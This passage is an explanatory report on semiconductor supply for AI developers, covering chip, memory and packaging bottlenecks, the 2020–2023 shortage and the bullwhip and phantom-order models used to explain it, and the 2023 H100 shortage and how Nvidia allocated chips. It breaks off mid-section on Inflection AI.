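# Semiconductor supply shocks and competition between AI developers

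## How AI chips are made and why supply is slow to change

AI developers compete for chips as well as for customers, researchers and investors. They train their models on specialised processors, then need more of the same processors to run those models for the public. A sudden shortage or surplus of these chips can change which developers keep up. How much it does so depends on how the chips are made, because a few firms make nearly all of them and need years to make many more.

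AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that by late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all accelerators and supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Nvidia's 2022 flagship, the H100, cost about $34,000. Compute is the computing power a developer can use, measured in chips, arithmetic operations or money. A lab is a company that develops frontier models, the most capable of their time.

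### Three inputs and the firms that make them

An accelerator starts with a processor die, a small rectangle of silicon that does the arithmetic. Factories print many dies on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and then cut it up. Current accelerators need the most advanced manufacturing processes, which the industry labels in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design their dies but own no factories that could make them, so they send the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

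TSMC's share is smaller, though still dominant, across all chips made to other firms' designs, including basic ones. The market researcher TrendForce put it at a record 72.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). It put Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4% (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026).

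High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the die and consists of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) stacked on top of one another so that data reaches the processor fast. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as much wafer as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so a factory line that switches to HBM takes more gigabytes away from phones and laptops than it adds in HBM. Three firms make HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026); the shares sum to 101% because of rounding. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인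 분석*.

Advanced packaging combines dies and memory stacks into one accelerator by mounting them side by side on a common base. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The memory firms therefore ship their HBM to TSMC, which both makes the dies and packages them with the memory for nearly all of the world's accelerators.

Economists measure this kind of dominance with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI industry. Advanced packaging scored 8,100 and HBM 4,174. The machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes, scored the full 10,000. Cloud computing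 scored 1,410. The use of frontier models, the market in which labs sell, scored only about 1,150, far below the hardware markets they depend on.

### The scarcest input sets the output

Because an accelerator needs all three inputs, a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Take an invented design with two dies and eight stacks of HBM, and suppose that in one month the factories turn out:

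| Input | Monthly supply | Needed per accelerator | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 200,000 | 2 | 100,000 |
| HBM stacks | 480,000 | 8 | 60,000 |
| Packaging slots | 80,000 | 1 | 80,000 |

The month's output is 60,000 accelerators, the smallest number in the last column. Doubling the supply of dies would not increase it. A 50% increase in HBM would supply enough for 90,000 accelerators, but output would rise by only a third, to 80,000, because packaging would then run out first.

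Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. Packaging and memory limited production, while wafers did not, since chip designers could outbid smartphone makers for them. These figures are modelled, because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity and Epoch AI had to infer the number of chips from revenue. Errors of that sort are too small to explain the gap between 90% and 12%.

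The input that most limits chip supply also changes over time. Packaging was the main limit in 2023, and by 2026 advanced wafers had joined memory as the scarcest inputs. A lab or chip designer that has secured plenty of one input may therefore still run short of another.

Akimitsu also concludes that the main danger with an input whose supply is concentrated is losing it altogether, because such inputs are usually a small part of the final product's cost and a higher price hardly matters. This is true of gallium, a metal that chipmakers use in small amounts and that comes almost entirely from China. It is less true of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which according to Epoch AI is the most expensive part of an accelerator. A memory shortage both raises the price buyers pay and reduces the amount they can get.

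### Why factories cannot catch up quickly

Even with free capacity, an order takes months to fill. Epoch AI estimates that the die is made about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaged about 8 weeks before. Any increase beyond existing capacity needs a new factory, which takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. The clean room accounts for most of the delay. Its air must be purer than an operating theatre's because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip, and it has to house machines such as ASML's, one of which weighs 165 tons. Factories are also expensive. TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in its Arizona site, which has one factory running and five more to come.

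Manufacturers can get only a little more output from their existing factories. TSMC has run its 3 nm lines at or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly by putting off maintenance. CNAS reports that customers have booked all of TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028, as well as all the capacity of a fourth Arizona factory on which construction has not begun. Similarly, the memory maker SK hynix now has long-term agreements with 14 major customers. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted…*, interprets these agreements as a break, for now, from the memory industry's old cycle of boom and bust. A lab that tries to buy late therefore cannot get some capacity at any price.

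Packaging is the exception, because packaging lines can be expanded much faster than factories for advanced wafers or memory. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, TSMC's packaging lines could handle 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, more than a fourfold rise.

Manufacturers also have good reason to hesitate before expanding. A factory costs nearly as much half empty as full, and demand may have disappeared by the time it opens, especially since buyers who fear rationing tend to order more than they need. Repeated cycles of overbuilding have cut the number of significant memory makers from over 20 in the 1990s to three. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has said he is "very nervous" about demand for AI chips and wants to be sure that his customers' orders are real. Economists would describe these problems as an adjustment cost,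 a cost that grows with the speed of expansion. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI and growth, includes such costs for computing capital, so investors in the model cannot get more chips immediately when they suddenly want more compute.

### What a lab does with its compute

Labs put compute to three uses. The most familiar is the training run, the long computation that produces a model. Before it come research experiments, in which staff try out ideas at small scale, generate training data and build models that the lab never releases. Afterwards the lab must serve customers, since every answer that a model gives also uses compute. (The industry calls this inference.)

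Experiments use much more compute than most people expect. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. Those runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. They made up 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The sample is small and the figures measure spending rather than computation, but final runs were a minority of spending at all three companies, whose budgets differed more than twentyfold.

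Serving customers takes most of the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and training. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on training and research that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers.

A lab short of compute has to limit how much its customers use, raise prices, run fewer experiments, train a smaller model, or offer a worse product. Each choice reduces its revenue or slows its progress, and lower revenue leaves less money for chips the following year. So a temporary shortage could in principle create a lasting gap between two labs that began as equals.

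The size of the gap depends on whether more efficient methods can replace compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute, roughly the position of the smaller Chinese developers. Such a lab can invent more efficient methods, but its rival has more compute for testing ideas and can usually pay researchers more. It can also copy published methods, but so can its rival. Its best chance of keeping up is distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one.

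Distillation works well on narrow tasks and less well on broad ones. A small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model about five times its size, scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 97.3% for the original. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 49.1% against 71.5%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortfall in compute but probably not a tenfold one. The evidence is patchy, and Epoch AI acknowledges in the same essay that the best models have not always used the most compute. Compute among the leading labs differs by a factor of two or three, so this conclusion leaves room for a well-run lab to overtake one with more compute.

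### How fast the world's supply is growing

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of low-precision (8-bit) operations by that of an H100. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and reached roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

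Epoch AI's newest figures point to slower growth. Quarterly additions of new chips have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. When additions grow at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at that rate too, so its growth should slow towards 2.5-fold a year unless production speeds up.

These numbers are approximate. Most of the intervals around the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, and the chips sold include some not yet installed. Growth also depends on the measure used. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which depends more heavily on memory and on the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

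A lab can temporarily grow its compute faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs with the most compute together used less than half of the total at the end of 2025. Suppose that two of them together hold 20% of the world's compute, and each quadruples its compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share then grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33), doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, no lab can grow much faster than the world's supply except by taking chips from a rival.

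### Shortage, glut and race

A shortage is a period in which buyers cannot get the chips they want at the going price. Chip prices rise during a shortage, but often not enough to bring demand back in line with supply, because long contracts fix many prices in advance and manufacturers often choose their buyers on other grounds. TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even where newer customers would pay more. Access in a shortage therefore depends on contracts and relationships as well as money. In a glut, chips sit unsold or idle and prices fall.

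Competition between AI labs becomes a race when each lab loses if another reaches a capability first. In an ordinary market, a firm that launches second because of a chip shortage loses some months of revenue but can still sell its product. In a race, the outcome depends on the order in which labs arrive, so a shortage that slows some labs more than others may decide it, while one that slows every lab equally doesn't change the order. Whether today's labs are in a race is debatable. Epoch AI points out that some Chinese developers may be aiming for cheap models rather than the most capable ones, and such developers lose little if another lab reaches the frontier first.

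A change in either supply or demand can cause a shortage or a glut. A supply shock, such as an earthquake in Taiwan or the opening of several new factories in the same year, changes how many chips factories can make or are allowed to sell. A demand shock changes how many chips buyers want. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off the largest demand shock so far, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled the following year. The world's output of accelerators has grown every year since then, but labs have run short because their orders grew faster. Chinese labs have also faced a supply shock since October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

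## The 2020–2023 chip shortage and the surplus that followed

The chip shortage that began in 2020 had little to do with AI. The scarcest chips were cheap ones made with old processes, and carmakers suffered most. In 2022 the shortage began to turn into a surplus, and memory makers lost money. The same manufacturers now supply the AI labs, and they plan new factories with that surplus in mind.

### From cancelled orders to missing cars

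Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics firms expected a downturn and cancelled chip orders. Chipmakers gave the freed capacity to other customers, and when demand for cars recovered, the carmakers could not get it back. According to CNAS, cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished on factory lots because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars.

Cancelled orders were only one cause of the shortage. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) also lists problems that began before the pandemic. Chipmakers had trouble buying machines to make older kinds of chips, and electric vehicles and 5G equipment needed more chips than the products they replaced. Factory fires, winter storms, energy shortages and COVID-19 shutdowns then cut output just as demand rose.

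The best-known estimate of the damage comes from the consulting firm AlixPartners. In January 2021 it expected the shortage to cost carmakers $60.6 billion in revenue that year, according to International Business Times (2021). It raised the estimate to $110 billion in May and $210 billion in September (AlixPartners, 2021). Between May and September its forecast of lost production also rose, from 3.9 million vehicles to 7.7 million, partly because of lockdowns in Malaysia. Carmakers had by then used up their stockpiles, Dan Hearsch of AlixPartners said in an interview carried by The Japan Times (2021).

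The $210 billion in lost revenue is a forecast made with three months of 2021 left. It equals about $27,000 per unbuilt vehicle, so it appears to be the number of unbuilt cars multiplied by an average price. If so, it leaves out any revenue carmakers recovered by charging more for the cars they did build. In January 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce gave almost the same numbers for the full year, nearly 8 million cars and more than $210 billion, but it credited the revenue figure to "some analysts" and may have been repeating the forecast.

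In September 2021 the department also sent a questionnaire to chip producers and buyers, and more than 150 companies replied, including nearly every major producer. Buyers' median stock of the chips they had most trouble getting had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days in 2021, while their median demand for these chips had risen by as much as 17%. A factory with three to five days of stock has to stop work if a chip plant abroad closes for two or three weeks. The figures come only from firms that chose to answer and cover only their problem chips, so they overstate how low stocks were across the whole industry.

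The scarce chips included microcontrollers, the small processors that run a car's brakes or windows, which factories make on 40 to 250 nm processes. They also included analog chips, which do tasks such as managing power, and some of these use an 800 nm process. An accelerator like the H100 needs a 4 nm process. One part of the industry can therefore have a severe shortage while another has none.

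Chipmakers responded by running their factories at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, a very high rate for machines that need regular maintenance. They also invested in new capacity and equipment. The industry had never spent more than $115 billion on these in one year, but its American trade association forecast close to $150 billion for 2021 and more for 2022. Ford and General Motors, having learned how little they knew about their own chip supply, made agreements directly with chip producers.

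### From double-booking to surplus

Buyers who could not get enough chips ordered more than they needed, often by placing the same order with several suppliers. In February 2022, MIT supply chain researcher Yossi Sheffi warned that over-ordering of chips was widespread and could contribute to a downturn (Supply Chain Digest, *Global Microchip Crisis Sewing Seeds of Recession, MIT's Yossi Sheffi Says*). UNSW BusinessThink's *The bullwhip effect in supply chains and how to prevent it* describes how supply chain managers in general double-ordered and overstocked when demand rebounded after the shutdowns.

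Chipmakers expanded too much because some of these orders did not reflect real demand. CNAS writes that the expansion left them with excess capacity and significant losses. Memory makers fared worst. In October 2022, SK hynix announced that it would halve its capital spending for 2023. Memory makers as a group cut investment in new factories in 2023 and 2024, while they were losing money, and these cuts helped cause the memory shortage of 2025–2026.

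The evidence about the surplus is weaker than the evidence about the shortage. CNAS blames the surplus on double-booking but doesn't estimate how many orders were duplicates. Demand for memory also fell steeply in 2022, which would have caused a surplus even without duplicate orders. Double-booking probably made the surplus larger.

### Why orders swing more than sales

By May 2021, commentators were describing the shortage as a case of the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass up a supply chain from shops to factories (Letzing, 2021, *What's the 'bullwhip effect' and how can we avoid crises*, World Economic Forum). Procter & Gamble noticed the effect with nappies, which its distributors ordered in surges and lulls even though babies use them at a steady rate.

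In a classroom experiment called the beer game, four players each run one firm in a supply chain and see only the orders of the player next to them. Orders swing more widely the closer a firm is to the factory. John Sterman, who reported the experiment in 1989, attributed this to error, because players forget about goods they have ordered but not yet received. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) showed that buyers who make no mistakes would produce the same pattern. Training can correct errors, but rational over-ordering will continue until someone changes the contracts or the information that buyers have.

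Lee and colleagues begin with a buyer for whom the effect does not arise. This buyer's demand follows a stable pattern, so there is nothing to learn from last month's sales. The supplier can always deliver, after a fixed delay. Placing an order costs nothing, and the price never changes. Such a buyer simply reorders each month what it sold the month before, and its orders vary exactly as much as its sales. Dropping any one of these four conditions produces a bullwhip:

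| Condition dropped | Cause of the bullwhip | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| Demand follows a stable pattern | Demand signal processing | Takes a good month as a sign of more to come and also raises its stock |
| The supplier can always deliver | Rationing game | Orders more than it needs to get a bigger share |
| Orders cost nothing to place | Order batching | Saves up its needs and orders rarely, in bulk |
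| The price never changes | Price variation | Stocks up when the price is low, then stops buying |

Order batching does the most harm when buyers order at the same time. Some manufacturers receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week, because their customers run the same monthly planning software. Price variation also distorts orders during a shortage, since a buyer who expects chips to cost more next quarter has reason to order them now.

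Demand signal processing can make a company's orders vary more than its demand. Suppose a parts maker forecasts its demand for a chip by averaging the last 8 months, and keeps enough chips in stock and on order to cover 4 months. Demand has been steady at 100 chips a month, so its target is 400. Then one month it uses 140. The average rises to 105 and the target to 420, so it orders 160 chips, 140 to replace those it used and 20 to meet the higher target. If demand then returns to 100, it orders 100 a month until the unusual month drops out of the average. The target then falls back to 400, and it orders only 80. Monthly demand varied by 40 chips, while monthly orders varied by 80.

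Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter that builds on their paper of 2000, give the general result. Write p for the number of periods in the average and L for the number of periods of demand that the stock must cover, which is set by the lead time. Each order replaces the latest period's demand and adjusts the target by L times the change in the average. That gives

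order = (1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × demand from the period that has just left the average.

If demand in one period is unrelated to demand in the next, the variance of the order is the sum of the two squared coefficients times the variance of demand, and so

Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

The two sides are equal for a buyer that keeps no safety stock, and a buyer that does keep one varies its orders at least this much. With L = 4 and p = 8, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so orders have at least 2.5 times the variance of demand, and a typical swing is at least about 58% larger. If the lead time grows until the buyer has to cover 8 periods (L = 8), the right-hand side doubles to 5. Lead times lengthen in a shortage, so orders become a less reliable guide to demand just when chipmakers need them to plan new factories.

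Simchi-Levi shows in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* that the variance ratios multiply along a supply chain when each firm sees only its customer's orders. Three firms in a row, each with L = 4 and p = 8, would pass on orders with at least 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 15.6 times the variance of final demand. If all three could see final demand, the ratio would be 8.5. In this example, sharing sales data removes nearly half of the variance and makes a typical swing about a quarter smaller, but the delays between firms remain.

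These results rest on some strong assumptions. The model lets buyers return surplus stock for free, although simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that this changes little. The assumption that demand in different periods is unrelated matters more. A buyer who knew this to be true would ignore last month's sales and produce no bullwhip effect, so the 2.5 is due as much to the buyer not knowing it as to the lead time. In most markets, a good month tends to follow a good month. With a correlation of 0.9 between one month and the next, the bound for a buyer using a moving average falls from 2.5 to about 1.85.

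Lee and colleagues consider the opposite case, a buyer who knows exactly how demand behaves and makes the best possible forecast. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same four periods to cover, their formula gives a ratio of about 2.8. Buyers with crude forecasts and buyers with the best possible ones amplify the swings by a similar amount, though for different reasons.

### The rationing game and phantom orders

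The double-booking of 2021 belongs to the rationing game. Suppose that three buyers each need 100 chips, that only 150 chips exist, and that the supplier shares them out in proportion to orders:

| Orders from A, B and C | A receives | B and C each receive |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 200, 200, 200 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose three buyers each need 100 chips, and a supplier with only 150 divides them in proportion to orders. If all three order what they need, each gets 50. If buyer A orders 200 instead, it accounts for half of the 400 chips ordered and gets 75. The extra 25 come out of B's and C's shares, so they do best to order more too. Once all three order 200, each is back to 50, and the supplier has orders for 600 chips from buyers who need 300. Any of them could still raise its share to 75 by doubling its order to 400.

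Phantom orders are orders for more chips than buyers need, placed to get a bigger share of scarce supply. Suppose three buyers each need 100 chips but order 200. The supplier then has orders for 600 chips, 300 more than the buyers need. Once the supplier can make 300 chips, each buyer gets its 100 and cancels the rest. Half of the order book disappears in a month, although nobody's need has changed.

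Buyers limit how much they inflate their orders only because they might receive everything they ask for. In the model that Lee and colleagues analyse, nobody knows in advance how much the supplier will produce, so a buyer who orders 200 chips might receive all 200 and have to store or write off the surplus. Each buyer weighs that risk against the cost of going short, and they prove that the resulting orders are still larger than they would be if supply were unlimited. When buyers can cancel more easily, the risk is smaller and phantom orders are larger.

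Suppliers can discourage inflated orders in several ways. They can ration scarce goods according to past purchases, as General Motors does with its dealers, so that a buyer gains nothing by ordering more than it needs. They can tell buyers how much they are producing, which reassures buyers who wrongly fear a shortage. They can also limit how much buyers may change their orders. Lee and colleagues describe a contract in which a buyer submits a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may revise it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and must then buy the final amount.

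Sharing chips by past purchases favours buyers who were large before the shortage, which matters for competition. If buyer A bought twice as much as B or C last year, it would receive 75 of the 150 chips, even if C has since grown and now needs the most. A fast-growing buyer that is honest about its needs may do badly under this method, and also under proportional sharing, which rewards exaggeration.

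### How much capacity to build

A chipmaker has to choose its capacity years before it knows demand, and it can lose money in both directions. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must buy the morning's papers before knowing how many people will want one. An extra unit of capacity is worth building as long as the chance of needing it, times the profit lost without it, is greater than the chance that it stands idle, times the cost of idleness. The best capacity K is the one at which the two balance:

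P(demand ≤ K) = cost of a unit short ÷ (cost of a unit short + cost of a unit idle).

Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, apply this ratio to a firm's production capacity. In an invented example, a chipmaker loses $3,000 in profit on every wafer it could have sold but cannot make, and a wafer's worth of idle capacity costs it $1,000. The ratio is 3,000 ÷ (3,000 + 1,000) = 0.75. The chipmaker's orders suggest that demand will be between 60,000 and 140,000 wafers a month, with every value equally likely. It should build capacity three quarters of the way up that range, which is 60,000 + 0.75 × 80,000 = 120,000 wafers a month.

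Now suppose it suspects phantom orders. It sees an even chance that half of the orders are phantoms, in which case real demand would lie between 30,000 and 70,000. Any capacity above 70,000 is certain to be enough in that case. For such a capacity, P(demand ≤ K) is 0.5 + 0.5 × (K − 60,000) ÷ 80,000, and this reaches 0.75 at K = 100,000. Suspicion has cut the best capacity by a sixth. The cut is deeper if an idle wafer costs as much as a missing one, so that the ratio is 0.5:

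| Cost of a unit short : cost of a unit idle | Best capacity if it trusts the orders | Best capacity if it suspects phantoms | Chance of a shortage if the orders were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 120,000 | 100,000 | rises from 25% to 50% |
| 1 : 1 | 100,000 | about 66,700 | rises from 50% to 92% |

The last column shows how much honest buyers lose because other buyers exaggerate their orders. If a supplier doubts orders that turn out to be genuine, it builds too little, and the resulting shortage gives buyers another reason to exaggerate. C. C. Wei faces this problem when he worries about whether demand for AI chips is real. TSMC could fully want to serve its customers and still be right to build less than they ask for.

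The rule assumes that a chipmaker can assign probabilities to different levels of demand, which is hard for a product as new as AI. It also ignores competitors. In a market with three memory makers, each has to guess how much the other two will build, and may build less to keep prices up or more to keep its share.

### What researchers have measured

The most detailed evidence of phantom orders comes from chipmakers' own purchases of factory equipment. Chipmakers send equipment makers forecasts, called soft orders, which they can change or cancel before committing to a purchase. The machines take months to build, so a supplier that waits for a firm order will often deliver late, while one that starts early may be left without a buyer.

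*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) followed 143 soft orders from a major chipmaker to one of its largest suppliers. The chipmaker cancelled 43 of them, or 30%, and changed the delivery date of 76 of the remaining 100. From the dates on which the supplier started work, the paper calculates what its costs must have been, assuming it was balancing them sensibly. The supplier largely ignored the forecasts it received, and acted as if a cancelled order cost about twice as much as late delivery and storing a finished machine about three times as much. In terms of the newsvendor rule, it was more worried about having too much than too little, the opposite of the 3 : 1 example.

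*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) covers a much larger set of 3,031 orders that one of the world's biggest chipmakers placed with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. Only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm. Suppliers punished the chipmaker for unreliable forecasts by taking longer to deliver the next machine when it had cancelled many orders in the previous three months. This delay was about two and a half to six and a half times as large when the industry was booming, since suppliers then had other customers to serve. The chipmaker retaliated by cancelling more of its orders from suppliers that had delivered late.

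Terwiesch and colleagues read this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off cooperating but each gains by cheating. Both firms would do best if the buyer forecast honestly and the supplier trusted its forecasts. The study covers a single, unusually powerful buyer, and its data run into the chip downturn of 2001, when some cancellations must have come from customers who really had stopped buying. Still, it shows that suppliers remember inflated orders and act on them, which the one-off rationing game leaves out, and that they act most strongly in a boom, when a buyer most needs its machines on time.

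Measurements of the bullwhip effect differ widely. *Cash-Flow Bullwhip Effect in the Semiconductor Industry* reports an average ratio of 2.77 for 238 chip companies between 2010 and 2020, close to the figures in the textbook examples above. Bray and Mendelson used the accounts of 4,297 public American companies between 1974 and 2008 and found a much smaller effect. Orders were more variable than sales at 65% of the companies, and the average increase in variance was 15.8%. For makers of electronic equipment, including chips, the increase was 28.9%, or a ratio of about 1.3. The first study's later period and narrower industry may explain part of the gap, as may its use of an average of ratios, which is sensitive to a few firms with very steady sales.

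The bullwhip effect can disappear altogether in data on whole industries. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) reports it in only 39 of 75 American industries, or 61 after removing seasonal patterns. Part of the reason is that many firms do the reverse of what the theory predicts. They know that sales rise before Christmas, so they build up stock in the autumn and keep their factories running at an even pace. Chip factories have an especially strong reason to do this because their fixed costs are high. In Bray and Mendelson's model, a firm smooths its orders if changing production is expensive and amplifies swings in them if running out of stock is expensive.

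Combining data from many firms also hides the bullwhip effect. Bray and Mendelson found that variance increased by an average of 15.8% for single companies, 5.5% when they combined companies into narrow industries, and 1.2% in broader industries. In the broadest groups, it decreased by 1.7%. When one firm over-orders while another under-orders, the two errors offset each other in the total. *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail* used weekly data on single products and found that combining products, places or weeks also made the effect look smaller than it was.

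So a weak bullwhip in industry data does not prove that suppliers see steady orders, because a supplier deals with particular customers, not an industry average. The objection still applies to the textbook numbers, because a typical firm in a typical year amplifies demand much less than the 2.5 in the worked example, and a third of firms do not amplify it at all.

During the 2020–2022 shortage, buyers' ordering mistakes added up instead of offsetting one another as they would in a typical year. Carmakers cut their orders in the same few months of 2020, and buyers of every kind padded theirs in 2021 because they feared the same shortage. The accelerator market is more exposed to this problem than most because four chip designers buy nearly all of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. If they all overestimate demand from AI labs, there are few other buyers whose orders could make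 up the difference.

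## The H100 shortage of 2023 and the fall in rental prices in 2024

The H100 shortage began in 2023, while memory makers were still cutting investment because of the post-pandemic surplus. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Nvidia's H100 arrived the following March. Cheah's *$2 H100s* recalls that investors were drawn to AI start-ups by the pitch that the new chip had three times the power of its predecessor, the A100, for twice the price, so a company that got it early might build a better model than OpenAI's. By April 2023, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were all limiting access to the GPU servers they rent out (IT Brew, 2023).

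The hourly rental price of an H100 rose above $8 in 2023 and fell below $2 in some markets by the summer of 2024. There is little sign that the fall helped new developers compete with the biggest labs, though such a large drop should have.

### The packaging bottleneck

On the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that the company had no trouble making dies for AI chips but did not have enough CoWoS packaging capacity for all of them. Wafers were easy to get because most other customers were buying less. TSMC expected its revenue to fall by about 10% that year, and AI processors accounted for only about 6% of revenue.

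In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that demand for CoWoS packaging had suddenly tripled, according to TrendForce. He told the newspaper Nikkei, in an interview quoted in AnandTech's *TSMC*, that TSMC was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs and would take a year and a half to catch up. Charlie Boyle, an Nvidia vice president, also blamed packaging and denied that Nvidia had misjudged demand, according to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023), though the sudden tripling suggests that someone had.

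Lead times of 36 to 52 weeks for H100 servers became normal, according to T0@st in *NVIDIA AI GPU Customers Reportedly Selling Off Excess Hardware*. An H100 with a list price of about $33,000 resold on eBay for $40,000 to $51,000 (*GPU Shortage Intensifies*).

### How Nvidia divided the chips

Nvidia raised its prices during the shortage, but not enough to bring demand down to supply, so it had to choose its customers. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023) is the most detailed account of how it did so, and draws on conversations with cloud executives and AI founders, most of them anonymous.

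Each cloud company had an allocation of H100s from Nvidia. Chips it requested for general use came out of that allocation, but it could receive extra chips if it requested them for a named start-up that Nvidia wanted to support. Nvidia preferred well-known companies, founders with strong reputations, and buyers who committed more money in advance. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that many in the industry also believed Nvidia favoured customers who bought its networking equipment.

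Pascal suspects that Nvidia also gave fewer H100s to clouds that design rival chips, such as Google and Amazon, though the article marks this as speculation. By its rough estimates, Google Cloud had about 25,000 H100s in August 2023, while CoreWeave had bookings for 35,000 to 40,000. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out accelerators, and Nvidia is one of its investors. Oracle had no rival chip, yet the research firm Omdia estimated that it bought 50,000 H100s, the same number as Google and Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia AI and HPC GPU sales reportedly approached half a million units* (2023). These figures fit the suspicion less well, although 50,000 may still have been generous for Oracle, whose cloud is much smaller than the other two. Google may also have wanted fewer H100s because it had its own TPUs.

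Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024, "We allocate fairly." He added that large cloud companies, which accounted for 40% of Nvidia's data-centre business, knew in advance how many chips they would get. *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply* (Robison, 2024) explains that Nvidia needed customers to believe him because those who suspected favouritism might order more than they needed or turn to its competitor AMD. Lee and colleagues proposed telling buyers about future supply as one remedy for phantom orders. The cloud companies got this information, but the start-ups that rented from them had only waiting lists to go by.

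### Who gained and who waited

In June 2023 Inflection AI, a Californian start-up, announced that it had secured 22,000 H100s and raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, planned to spend at least 95% of the money on GPUs. Despite its supply of chips, Inflection lost Suleyman and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

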